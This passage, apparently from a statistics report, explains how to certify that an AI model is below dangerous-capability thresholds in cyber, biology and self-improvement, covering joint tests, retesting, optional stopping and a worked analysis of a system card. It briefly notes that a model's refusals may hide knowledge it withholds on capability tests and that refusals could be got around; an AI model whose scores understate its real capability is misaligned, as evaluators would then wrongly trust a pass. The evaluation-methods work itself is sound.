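Berger's test can also pass a model at one level and fail it at a more lenient one. Suppose the two $z$ values are 1.3 and 1.6. At the 5% level, both are between 1.28 and 1.645, so the model passes. At the 6% level, the first two cut-offs are 1.55 and 1.18, so the values are in different bands and the model fails. A test is coherent if a result that passes at one level also passes at every more lenient level. Berger's test is not coherent, so its p-value does not have the usual meaning of the strictest level at which a result passes.

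Researchers studying mediation have tried to gain power without this problem. In mediation, one thing affects another through an intermediate step, as when a training course raises earnings by improving a skill. The effect is the product of two coefficients, one for each step, so it is zero if either coefficient is zero. The null hypothesis of no effect is therefore also a union, and the standard test again rejects too rarely near the corner, where both coefficients are zero. At the corner itself, the 5% likelihood-ratio test rejects only 0.25% of the time.

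Hillier, van Garderen and van Giersbergen (2022), in *Improved Tests for Mediation*, first prove that for some levels, including 5%, there is a test that in large samples has exactly the stated error rate everywhere in the null. It is not coherent. They then propose a simpler rule, which rejects the null at the 5% level if

$$v_1>3.841 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{v_1}{v_2}>0.8744,$$

where $v_1$ is the smaller and $v_2$ the larger of the two squared $t$-statistics. The first condition is the likelihood-ratio test. The second adds results in which the two statistics are nearly equal in size. This rule is coherent, but they prove that its error rate cannot be exactly right. They can modify it to stay within 5% everywhere, but the modified rule is not coherent.

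Coherence also doesn't resolve Perlman and Wu's main objection. The simple rule rejects the null when both $t$-statistics are 0.1, which is hardly any evidence, but not when one is 1 and the other 1.5. *Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis* (2021) instead builds tests that are optimal under decision-theoretic criteria and keep the error rate within its limit over the whole null. Neither method applies directly to capability thresholds, because a mediation effect can be positive or negative, whereas a certificate only concerns rates below a limit.

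### Testing every point in the null

*A novel finite-sample testing procedure for composite null hypotheses via pointwise rejection* (Park and Wang, 2026) gives a procedure for cases where an evaluator has a good small-sample test for any one exact set of true values but not for a whole region of them. The procedure tests each point in the null region separately and rejects the null only if it rejects every point. Because rejecting every point is hard, each test can use a more lenient significance level.

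For a null of the form "$\theta_1\le 0$ or $\theta_2\le 0$", an overall level of 5% corresponds to about 26% for each point. With two independent normal estimates, each with a standard error of 1, a test of a single point at the 26% level rejects it if the estimates are more than 1.645 away in straight-line distance. Every point in the L-shaped null is rejected only if the estimates are more than 1.645 from the nearest edge, so both $z$ values must exceed 1.645. In this case the procedure is the same as the intersection-union test and has the same power.

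Park and Wang tested the procedure on a regression with two coefficients, where the null was that at least one is zero or negative. With one coefficient at zero and the other clearly positive, it wrongly rejected the null between 4.7% and 5.5% of the time for samples of 5 to 100 observations. With both at zero, the corner of the null region, the rate was lower and fell as the sample grew, so the procedure does not remove the bias there. In another example with a more complicated null region, the error rate reached 6.8% with five observations.

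This could be useful for evaluations in which success depends on unknowns the evaluator must allow for, such as how severe each grader is. For separate sets of yes-or-no items, each threshold already has an exact test, with a strict guarantee rather than the approximate one that Park and Wang's test gives.

### Choosing from a large menu of rules

Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, ask how close the intersection-union test comes to the best possible test when the union has very many parts. They study classifiers that may decline to answer. A vendor claims that at least one rule from a menu fixed in advance would let the classifier answer, say, 90% of inputs with an error rate of at most 10%. A rule might be to answer only when the classifier's confidence score is in certain intervals. To refute the claim, an auditor must show that every rule on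 the menu fails.

The intersection-union test does this without a correction for the size of the menu, just as it needs none for the number of thresholds. But a larger menu still makes a false claim harder to refute. With many rules to choose from, one of them will probably look better on the audit data than it really is, and the auditor needs enough data for this luck to average out. Suppose each rule can use up to $K$ intervals, the classifier must answer a share $\kappa$ of inputs, and the rules miss the error target by a margin $\gamma$. The test then needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

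$$\frac{K(1-\kappa)}{\kappa\gamma^2}.$$

Cieślak and Czyżewski prove that, when $K$ is large, $\gamma$ is small and $\kappa$ is fixed, no valid audit that must detect every false claim with that margin can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. A high $\kappa$ reduces the menu's overhead because the vendor has less freedom to choose which inputs to skip. In their simulations with four intervals, the overhead was 4.4 times smaller at $\kappa=0.9$ than at $\kappa=0.5$.

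An audit can use fewer examples if it only has to detect false claims of a particular kind. When errors are equally common at every confidence score, a different audit needs a number of examples that grows with $\sqrt K$ instead of $K$, provided the margin is small enough. This audit remains valid if errors follow another pattern, but it may then have little power. If the error rate can vary with the score in unknown ways, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to $K$, up to a logarithmic factor.

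To get the saving, the audit must sometimes reject the vendor's claim even though one of the rules appears to work on the audit data. Cieślak and Czyżewski compare refusing to do this with monotonicity, citing Perlman and Wu. In both settings, a more powerful test has to go against what the observed scores seem to show. This is easier to justify in the audit, because the best-looking of many rules has probably benefited from luck, whereas a capability's score is not chosen as the best of many.

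Their sample-size results do not carry over to a few fixed thresholds. In their setting, rejecting the union null refutes a vendor's claim, whereas here it certifies a model. Their auditor also tests a very large menu of overlapping rules on the same data, while a certificate has perhaps three or ten thresholds, each with its own items. With separate item sets, the number of items needed per capability grows only slowly with the number of thresholds.

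## What does a pass mean when many models or many attempts are tested?

The false-pass guarantee applies when the developer chooses one model before seeing the certification results and tests it once. But a developer may train hundreds of versions, retest one that failed, or end an evaluation as soon as the results look good. Each of these gives a dangerous model extra chances to pass.

Suppose the false-pass rate is exactly 5% and a developer makes 20 independent attempts, either with 20 dangerous models or with one dangerous model on 20 fresh sets of items. The chance of at least one false pass is

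$$1-0.95^{20}=64\%.$$

In the running example, a specialist at the cyber threshold passes 2.8% of the time, so it has a 44% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Models well over a threshold gain much less from repeated attempts. A model that can solve 30% of cyber tasks passes 0.06% of the time, and 20 attempts raise its chance of passing at least once to only 1.2%.

### Searching for a model that passes

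Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer who searches through up to 100 candidate models. Every candidate was harmful, with a true score that had fallen by 2.05 points when the tolerated loss was 2. Each had 2,048 test examples. A single candidate passed the 5% test about 3.6% of the time. When the developer could release any of 100 candidates that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. The simulation treated the candidates' results as independent. Versions of one model tested on the same items would tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure would probably be lower, though a developer could not rely on this.

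The simplest protection is to choose one model using separate development data and test only that model on the certification items. A developer who wants to test several models on those items can use one of two corrections.

One option is to split the permitted error among the models, so that their levels add up to 5%. With 100 candidates at 0.05% each, harmful releases in the simulation fell from 97.5% to 3.0%. The split doesn't depend on the number of thresholds, because each model still needs no correction for the number of tests it must pass. But with small item sets, splitting makes it harder for a safe model to pass. The table shows this for the running example, assuming a safe model with a true rate of 5% on each capability and independent results.

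| Models tested | Level for each | Cut-off (of 40) | Chance that the safe model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 | 64% |
| 5 | 1% | 2 | 31% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0 | 0.2% |

The other correction is to put the models in a fixed order before seeing the certification results. The developer tests each in turn at the full 5% level, stops at the first failure, and may release any model that passed before it. The developer can certify a dangerous model only if the first dangerous one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

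When models are tested in a fixed order, testing stops at the first failure. This suits a developer with small, medium and large versions of a model, who can test them from weakest to strongest and certify each version that passes before the first failure. If the order is poor, a dangerous model placed early will usually end the testing before safer ones can be certified.

### Retesting after a failure

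A developer whose model fails the biology test may retrain it to remove biology knowledge and test it again. Zhang and colleagues treat the retrained model as a new attempt. It needs new test data, or a sequential plan fixed in advance, because the developer used the first results to decide what to change.

New items make the second test valid on its own, but the chance of a false pass over both attempts can still be almost 10%. To limit this total, Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error among the attempts in advance. In the running example, a developer could plan one attempt with a cut-off of 3 and, if it fails, up to two more with a cut-off of 2, each with 40 new items per capability. A model at the cyber threshold would pass these attempts with probabilities of at most 2.8%, 0.8% and 0.8%, so its total chance of passing is at most 4.4%.

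With this plan, the safe model's chance of passing at some point rises from 64% to 83%. But it passes a single test with 44 items per capability 81% of the time, so a developer would do better to write four more items per capability at the start than to keep two more sets in reserve.

Someone also has to decide which attempts share the 5% chance of a false pass. If a regulator tests 20 models from different companies, and each is too dangerous to certify but has the full 5% chance of passing, it should expect about one false pass. Splitting the 5% across companies would lower that number, but each company's chance of being certified would then depend on how many rivals had applied. It seems more reasonable to split the 5% among one developer's attempts to certify the same model and its repaired versions.

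### Checking the results as they come in

Optional stopping, where an evaluator looks at the results during the test and stops when they are favourable, has the same effect as retesting. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance that a trial comparing two equally good treatments will find a significant difference at some point if the analyst tests at the 5% level at each look. The chance is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

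In the running example, suppose a developer checks the cyber results after every item and stops as soon as the exact test would pass. The model then passes if it solves none of the first 14 items, at most one of the first 22, at most two of the first 30, or at most three of the first 37. A specialist at the cyber threshold passes 9.8% of the time under this procedure, compared with 2.8% if the developer checks only after all 40 items.

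Recent work on AI evaluation finds that error rates rise when evaluators check results repeatedly. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 evaluations of poker-playing agents in which the true effect was zero. Stopping at the first favourable check gave a false claim in 61% of them, typically after only 59 hands. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good models, checked 200 times. Methods designed for a single check made errors in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with less than 4% when the evaluator checked only once. A test designed for repeated checks made errors in 1.6% of runs.

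### Tests that allow early stopping

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test for choosing between two exact hypotheses. After each observation, the evaluator computes how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio is high or low enough to choose between them.

For the cyber threshold, the two hypotheses could be a true rate of 20% and a true rate of 5%. A failed item is 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875 times as likely at 5% as at 20%, and a solved item is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 times as likely. After $n$ items and $x$ successes, the ratio is

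$$E_n = 1.1875^{\,n-x}\times 0.25^{\,x}.$$

The model clears the threshold if this ratio ever reaches 20, which is one divided by 5%. (Wald's test also has a lower boundary, at which the evaluator gives up.)

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares such quantities to a gambler's winnings. The gambler bets that the null hypothesis is false, at odds that give no advantage on average if it is true. Here, the gambler starts with one dollar, gains 18.75% whenever the model fails an item, and loses three quarters of the money whenever it succeeds. At a true rate of exactly 20%, the average multiplier is

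$$0.8\times 1.1875+0.2\times 0.25=1,$$

so the game is fair. At any higher rate the gambler loses on average, so the bet is valid for the whole null hypothesis. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that one dollar ever grows to 20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator looks. One divided by the highest value reached so far is an always-valid p-value, meaning that it keeps its guarantee whenever the evaluator stops.

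The table shows when a model can clear the threshold, and how often two models have cleared it by then.

| Items so far | Successes allowed | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 39.7% | 1.8% |
| 27 | 1 | 63.4% | 2.9% |
| 36 | 2 | 77.2% | 3.5% |
| 45 | 3 | 85.4% | 3.9% |
| 54 | 4 | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| 63 | 5 | 93.7% | 4.3% |

This freedom requires stricter cut-offs. A model that solves 3 of 40 items passes the ordinary exact test, but its ratio is only about 9, short of the required 20. The developer can then add items without starting again, and if the model failed the next five, the ratio would pass 20. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes how a second team can continue a first team's test by multiplying the first team's ratio by its own. A regulator could use this method to add its own items to a developer's evaluation.

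According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, a sequential test of this kind needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability. The developer still has to write the full set of items in advance, so the test only saves work in running and grading them. This is useful if experts grade the biology answers by hand. Unused items can also stay secret for the next model.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, apply similar reasoning to the smaller decision of when to release a program that an AI system repeatedly revises after seeing its test score. Their null hypothesis is that the system cannot solve the task. They prove that releasing the program after the first good result is unsafe. If every attempt has at least a 5% chance of a misleadingly good result, the chance of a false release within 20 attempts is at least 63%.

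The method compares each program's score with the scores of 170 incorrect programs that had scored well, which gives a p-value for each attempt. It then converts the p-values into bets and releases the program when the winnings reach the required level. In the experiment, a small open model made ten attempts at each of 178 programming tasks. The release rule used the results of 30 tests per task, and 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. On 30 tasks, none of the ten attempts was correct.

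| Release rule | Releases on the 30 unsolved tasks | Releases on the other 148 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | 77% | 78% |
| Test score is stable | 23% | 93% |
| One p-value below 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Accumulated evidence, 5% level | 0% | 74% |

Of the 170 incorrect programs, 24 had perfect scores on the visible tests, so even a perfect score had a p-value of about 15%, and the single p-value never triggered a release. Accumulating the evidence solved this because each further perfect score multiplied the winnings by about 1.6.

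The result is encouraging but doesn't prove a 5% error rate, because no false releases on 30 tasks still leaves an upper bound of 9.5% on that rate. The guarantee therefore depends on assuming that, whatever has happened so far, an unsolvable task is no more likely to produce a high score than the pool of incorrect programs. This assumption is questionable because an incorrect program that gets a perfect score once will probably get one again after a minor revision. A capability test avoids this problem if every bet uses a new, independently drawn item.

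Evaluators may also want to choose each item based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) recommends betting methods for adaptive audits because they control errors under sampling schemes for which ordinary p-values are not valid. For a certificate, though, the bet is fair only if a model at the threshold has at least a 20% chance of succeeding on each new item. Switching to harder items after a few successes would break this condition.

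### Stopping early with several thresholds

Sequential tests combine across thresholds in the same way as ordinary ones. *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints* (Schüler, Kieser and Rauch, 2017) describes a drug trial with one interim analysis and two endpoints, both of which must succeed. The trial stops early for success only if both endpoints meet the interim significance levels, and for failure if either endpoint looks very unlikely to succeed.

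An AI evaluator can run a separate bet for each capability and certify the model once all three bets have reached 20, even if they reach it at different times. If the model is over the cyber threshold, a false pass requires the cyber bet to reach 20 at some point, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the other bets' results. The evaluator can therefore stop testing biology once the biology bet reaches 20 and keep testing cyber.

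If the test uses up to 63 items per capability and the results are independent, a model with a true rate of 5% on each capability passes 82% of the time. The test uses about 31 items per capability on average, whereas a fixed-length test with a similar chance of passing needs 44.

Stopping early because of a failure saves even more testing on dangerous models. In this plan, a sixth success on any capability rules out a pass, and a model that solves half of all cyber tasks reaches its sixth success after about 12 items. Schüler and colleagues note that stopping for failure never raises the false-positive rate, because it only removes chances to pass. But stopping too readily can fail models that should pass. They warn that a trial that stops whenever an interim p-value exceeds 0.2 may lose a lot of power, while one that stops only when it exceeds 0.8 rarely stops when it should.

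### What share of passing models is dangerous?

Even if a developer follows all these rules, a 5% false-pass rate means only that 5% of dangerous models pass. Users want to know what share of certified models are dangerous. That share can be higher or lower than 5%, because it also depends on what fraction of submitted models are dangerous and how often safe ones pass.

Let $\pi$ be the share of tested models that are dangerous, $a$ the chance that a dangerous model passes and $s$ the chance that a safe one does. By Bayes' rule,

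$$P(\text{dangerous}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)s}.$$

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous (specialists at the cyber threshold) and 900 are safe (a true rate of 5% on every capability). About 3 of the dangerous models (2.8%) and 576 of the safe ones (64%) pass, so about 0.5% of passing models are dangerous. The next table varies the share of dangerous models and the ability of the safe ones.

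| Dangerous share of tested models | Dangerous share of passing models, if safe models have 5% rates | If safe models have 10% rates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 27% |
| 90% | 29% | 77% |

The test has the same false-pass rate in every cell. The last column is much worse because safe models with 10% rates pass only 7.6% of the time. Low power makes each pass less informative, so it is a problem for safety as well as for developers. In an extreme case, a pass can even be evidence that a model is dangerous. A safe model with 15% rates passes less often than the cyber specialist, so if developers submitted equal numbers of the two, 93% of those that passed would be dangerous.

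### Why correlation matters for this share

Pollanen studies precision, the share of passing models that are acceptable. In the main example, developers submit 100 unacceptable models for every acceptable one. Each test passes an unacceptable model 30% of the time and fails an acceptable one 5% of the time. A model must pass every test, and the goal is 99% precision. The number of tests needed depends on how correlated the underlying scores are across tests, both among acceptable models and among unacceptable ones.

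| Correlation | Tests needed for 99% precision | Acceptable models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

If the tests are independent, each one removes 70% of the remaining unacceptable models, and about 0.007% of all unacceptable models pass all eight. If the tests are correlated, a flaw that one test misses is likely to be missed by the next. Developers can compensate by adding tests, but each added test also fails some acceptable models.

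A modest error in the assumed correlation can greatly change the share of passing versions that are acceptable. Pollanen considers a training run that produces 500 versions of a model, 10 of them acceptable, and a set of 12 tests. At a correlation of 0.2, about 94% of passing versions are expected to be acceptable. At 0.4, the share falls to 62%, and the expected number of unacceptable versions that pass rises from 0.4 to 4.3.

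The 5% level of an intersection-union test is a ceiling on its false-pass rate, and it holds however correlated the results are. But the share of passing models that are dangerous depends on the actual false-pass rate, which can be anywhere below that ceiling. Suppose half of all tested models are dangerous, at 20% on all three capabilities, and the rest are at 5% on all three. Then 0.004% of passing models are dangerous if the three results are independent, and 3.2% are if they are fully dependent.

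Correlation matters less when the dangerous models are specialists. If they are cyber specialists rather than models at all three thresholds, 4.3% of passing models are dangerous when results are independent and 3.2% when results are fully dependent. The share falls because dependence helps safe models pass, while a specialist passes 2.8% of the time in either case. Pollanen's example is different because all the tests measure the same requirement, so many tests have a chance to catch each flaw.

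Precision is also very hard to guarantee from data. Pollanen gives a method that uses exact binomial bounds and needs no model of the correlation. In the same example, if we choose from a shortlist of 20 passing rules and assume that at least 30% of acceptable models pass, the method would require about 221,000 models known to be unacceptable, none of which passed. Nobody has anywhere near that many dangerous frontier models. By contrast, a few dozen items per capability are enough to limit a false-pass rate.

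### Probabilities and losses instead of error rates

In *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* (1998), a response to an article by Roger Berger and Jason Hsu on tests for generic drugs, the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley argued that regulators should base decisions on expected loss rather than error rates. Because a regulator has to accept or reject the drug, he thought it should state how bad each mistake would be, express its uncertainty as a probability distribution, and accept the drug if the expected loss is negative. A significance test limits one kind of error but doesn't account for the harm of rejecting a good drug.

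Lindley compared a decision analysis with the two one-sided tests procedure at the 5% level, using equivalence limits of plus and minus 1 and a standard error of 0.2. The decision analysis treated accepting a very different drug as 19 times as serious as rejecting an identical one. It accepted any estimate between −0.98 and 0.98, while the two one-sided tests accepted only those between −0.66 and 0.66.

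The gap comes from the shape of the loss. Lindley's loss function rises smoothly, so accepting a drug just outside the limits adds little loss. The standard test behaves as if the loss jumped from its lowest to its highest value at the limit. Lindley thought that jump unrealistic, but he suspected that his smooth curve changed too slowly and preferred something in between.

This criticism applies to capability thresholds too. A model that can solve 21% of cyber tasks is hardly more dangerous than one that can solve 19%, and the 20% threshold is partly arbitrary. Stating the losses would also make developers and regulators say openly how much they value releasing a safe model.

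For a single capability, the two approaches can agree. Suppose every true cyber rate is equally likely beforehand, the loss jumps at 20%, and a wrong release is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The developer should release the model if the probability that it is over the threshold is at most 5%. This probability is 2.4% after 3 successes in 40 and 6.6% after 4. The cut-off is therefore 3, as in the exact test.

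With three capabilities, suppose the model solves 3 items in each set and the prior beliefs about the capabilities are independent. The probability that at least one capability is over its threshold is then about 7%, and the intersection-union test passes the model but the expected-loss rule does not. They differ because small doubts about each capability add up in this probability, whereas the false-pass rate is calculated for one fixed set of true capability levels at a time. A developer who reads a certificate as "95% sure that the model is below every threshold" can therefore be mistaken even when every assumption of the test holds.

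The approaches also treat early stopping differently. A Bayesian probability depends on the results and not on the reason for stopping, so it needs no correction for repeated looks. But if a developer checks after every cyber item and stops once the probability of being over the threshold is at most 5%, a specialist at exactly 20% would pass within 40 items about 12% of the time. A regulator worried about a developer who searches for favourable moments to stop has good reason to care about that pass rate, although Bayesians can reply that this specialist is only one of many possible models.

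*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* uses decision analysis to calculate how many test prompts are needed. It compares an unsafe model, which gives harmful responses to 1% of prompts, with an acceptable one, which does so for 0.5%. If the two are equally likely beforehand and releasing the unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the developer should release only after 915 prompts with no harmful response. Limiting the unsafe model's chance of passing to 5% requires only 299 such prompts. If the harmful-response rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the decision rule requires 9,204.

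Lindley's approach depends on agreement about the loss and the prior, which Lindley said should be open to criticism. Such agreement is hard to get when a developer profits from a pass. Suppose the true cyber rate is either 5% or 20%, and the model solves 6 of 40 items. Someone who started with even odds would now think the higher rate 92% likely. A developer who started 99.9% sure of the lower rate would still be almost 99% sure of it, and would release the model.

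An error-rate guarantee doesn't require a prior or a base rate, so a developer and a regulator who disagree about both can still check it. It is therefore the better choice for the final test, provided they fix the permitted attempts beforehand. The losses from each kind of error can still help set the significance level. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal, a level of about 1% makes more sense than 5%, and the cut-off on 40 items falls from 3 to 2.

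## Can developers' current evaluations support such a certificate?

The 20% thresholds in the running example are invented. A developer seeking a real certificate would have to start from the thresholds in its own safety framework and the test results in its system card, the safety report that companies publish with a new model.

### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, but OpenAI still applied both levels to the models it released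 in September and November.

OpenAI defines its capability levels in prose. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines High capability in biology as giving "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Critical means helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In the third category, AI self-improvement, a model is High if its impact is comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher an assistant, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

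None of these is a success rate on a population of tasks, and someone has to decide what counts as "meaningful" help or "many" systems. OpenAI does set numerical "indicative thresholds" for individual evaluations, and takes most of those in biology from the scores or opinions of human experts. A score above one of these thresholds is evidence that the model has reached a level, but does not define the level.

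Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that combine an analysis of a model's capabilities with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes that addition but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

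Anthropic has moved away from strict thresholds. The first version of its policy tied each capability level to required mitigations, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the new version puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out, and more on overall risk. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and includes regular Risk Reports and external review.

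Developers usually make the final decision internally. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a safety case before a model is broadly deployed, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

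### Thresholds that models have already crossed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and treats it as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI gave its two November successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the same ratings in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but rated only GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

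None of these models can be certified as below every threshold, because their developer already accepts that the union null is true. Setting the thresholds at the higher level doesn't help, since all three models are Critical in cybersecurity.

Showing that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the cybersecurity threshold took far less statistical work than showing that a model has not crossed it would. OpenAI's experts asked it to attack a widely used browser without giving it any hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. One such success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but one failure is very weak evidence that the ability is absent.

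Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that safety cases for advanced AI typically rely on three kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the model lacks the dangerous capability, a control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, and an alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A joint certificate is a statistical inability argument. For GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI has to rely on its safeguards and the model's behaviour instead.

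A narrower certificate is still conceivable. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, and an intersection-union test could in principle support both claims together. The certificate would need a prominent notice that it excludes cybersecurity.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that evaluations and expert assessments had led it to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability. This wording is also close to the logic of a certificate because, like the union null, it presumes danger until the evidence excludes it.

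### Applying the joint test to one system card

GPT-6 Astra's system card comes closest to supplying what the test needs in biology, where OpenAI gives the number of items, the score and the indicative threshold for four evaluations of High capability:

- The virology test has 322 questions about laboratory problems. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The threshold is 31%, roughly the 80th percentile among 36 expert virologists.
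- ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions in which the model must find the error in a published laboratory procedure. The threshold is 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists.
- The tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions on things people normally learn by doing. The threshold is 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers.
- TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions on unpublished procedures. The threshold is 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts.

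To check whether the exact joint test would certify the model as below all four thresholds, we first find the cut-off for each evaluation. On ProtocolQA, a model exactly at the 54% threshold would solve 49 or fewer of the 108 items 4.5% of the time and 50 or fewer 6.6% of the time, so the cut-off is 49.

The next step is to turn the percentages into counts. Astra scored 41.36% on ProtocolQA, which is 44.7 successes out of 108. Two of the other scores also don't convert to whole numbers, probably because OpenAI averaged several runs. Rounding up to the next whole number is a reasonable approximation, but the result is no longer exact.

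Finally, OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous biology questions, so a low score may be due to refusals. OpenAI therefore also reports an adjusted score that counts refusals as successes. The table shows both scores, with p-values in brackets.

| Evaluation | Items | Indicative threshold | Exact cut-off | Successes, refusals as failures | Successes, refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
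| Virology | 322 | 31% | 85 | 180 (over 99.9%) | 204 (over 99.9%) |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 54% | 49 | 45 (0.7%) | 49 (4.5%) |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 42 | 38 (0.2%) | 54 (99%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 46 | 76 (over 99.9%) | 99 (over 99.9%) |

The joint p-value is the largest of the four, which is over 99.9% in both columns. The model therefore fails to qualify for the certificate, which agrees with OpenAI's decision to treat it as High.

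The verdict on the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. The model is easily certified as below the threshold if refusals count as failures, but not if they count as successes, which brings its score to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the model separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which here would give about 38 out of 44, or 86%. Leaving them out assumes the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the others. Counting refusals as successes is the only safe choice for a certificate, because the model may know every answer it withheld and someone may find a way around the refusals.

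A version of the model without refusal training would largely avoid the problem. OpenAI used one for some of its Critical-level tests, and SecureBio had access to one for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). But such a version doesn't always score higher. It scored 0.35 on one protein test, while the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, and OpenAI sensibly reported the higher result.

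ProtocolQA is the only test that the model clears under both treatments, and its adjusted score of 49 is exactly at the cut-off. If the indicative threshold were 53% instead of 54%, the p-value would be about 7% and the model would fail, but nobody knows expert performance to within one percentage point. If the 19 scientists were a random sample of their profession, a 95% confidence interval for the profession's 80th percentile would run from their 12th-lowest score to their highest. On the same assumption, there is a 7% chance that all 12 experts on TroubleshootingBench were below their profession's 80th percentile. The joint test treats each threshold as a fixed number, so its 5% level ignores this uncertainty.

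TroubleshootingBench also has three questions on each of its 52 procedures. If the model's score had been near the threshold, a valid test would have had to treat the procedures as the items. The score is so far above the threshold that the grouping makes no difference here.

### The claims that the model is below a threshold

The exercise above concerns a level that OpenAI agrees the model has reached. A certificate would have to support the two claims that the model is below a level, and the published numbers are not sufficient for that.

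For self-improvement, one evaluation tests whether a model can diagnose 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. Astra diagnosed 32 of them (78.05%). OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High capability but does not give the threshold in the accompanying text. With 32 successes, the exact test would support OpenAI's claim only if the threshold were above about 88%. If it were 80%, a model exactly at the threshold would diagnose 32 or fewer bugs 44% of the time. OpenAI mentions no indicative thresholds in its discussion of the category's four other evaluations, one of which involves speeding up the training of a small language model.

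OpenAI does publish indicative thresholds for its four current evaluations of Critical capability in biology, and Astra is on the safe side of all of them:

| Evaluation | Measure | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of viral shells | rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Protein function | mean R² | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | composite score | 0.45 | 0.75 |
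| Evolution of bacterial viruses | prediction error (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The binomial test doesn't apply to these four scores because they are not counts of successes. A rough calculation is possible for the first score, which is based on the model's predictions for 1,100 protein variants. If the variants are independent, the model's correlation is about 3.4 standard errors below the threshold, enough to pass comfortably. But the standard error reflects only the choice of variants. The model might build a better or worse predictor in another run, and its success might differ on other proteins. The other three scores are reported without standard errors, and the cell-entry test covers only three viruses, so a larger set might give a quite different result.

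OpenAI concludes that it need not treat the model as Critical because no score crossed its threshold. This is the point-estimate rule, which passes a model at the threshold about half the time. The large gaps between scores and thresholds in three of the four tests make an error from sampling alone seem unlikely, but OpenAI gives no error rate. It calls the thresholds preliminary and says setting them is difficult. It set the thresholds for the three new tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

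The joint test therefore cannot certify GPT-6 Astra even for these two claims. OpenAI would have to add:

- a number for each capability threshold, with reasons to think that a model below it cannot do what the prose describes
- the indicative threshold for every evaluation that counts towards the decision, fixed before testing
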